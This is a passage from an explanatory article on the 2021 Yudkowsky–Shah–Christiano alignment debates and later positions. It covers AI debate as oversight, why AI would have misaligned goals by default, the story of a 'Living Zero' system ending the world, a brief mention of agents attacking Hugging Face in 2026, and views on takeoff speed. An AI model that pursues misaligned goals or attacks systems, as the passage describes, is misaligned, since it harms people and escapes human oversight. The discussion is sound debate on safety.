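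- **Can people supervise AI with the help of other AI?** Shah proposed having two copies of an AI debate while a human judges. Yudkowsky didn't believe the method would ever produce AI strong enough to matter. Shah wanted to know what would go wrong if it did, but later decided that his question made no sense within Yudkowsky's view.
- **Why would AI have the wrong goals by default?** Shah complained that the answers he got often assumed a misaligned goal and then described what it would lead to. Yudkowsky came back later to answer him, because he was unhappy that the series would otherwise stop at an unanswered major question. The log contains no reply from Shah.
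- **Which kind of AI will be the dangerous one?** Yudkowsky's story has a successor to MuZero, called "Living Zero", end the world while text-only versions of GPT-5 are still not very good at designing nanosystems. Shah thought that training on text could eventually reach the deep patterns behind science, though probably not in a form that could compete.

Later events bear most on the last of these. If the dangerous AI belongs to a different family from the chatbots people use, we may learn little about it from the chatbots' failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came from the language-model side of the field, which makes it easier to argue that people have been watching the right kind of system. But developers now train these models on many tasks besides predicting text and pleasing human raters, so they aren't quite the systems Yudkowsky was dismissing. He had also said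 that fairly small changes to the architecture could make his predictions no longer hold, and that the changed model would go wrong as Living Zero does.

### Later positions

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2021 Yudkowsky had talked mostly about what the first builders of AGI would have to do, and had expected governments not to react. He now asks much more of governments, though this doesn't show that he expects more from them. A campaign for a halt can succeed only if governments become alarmed in time, so the fourth step matters more to his plans than it did in 2021.

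According to second-hand evidence, Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. If this is accurate, he has moved towards Yudkowsky's view on speed since 2021. A faster takeoff would leave people less time to study weak systems, but Christiano's claim that people can learn from such systems doesn't depend only on a slow takeoff.
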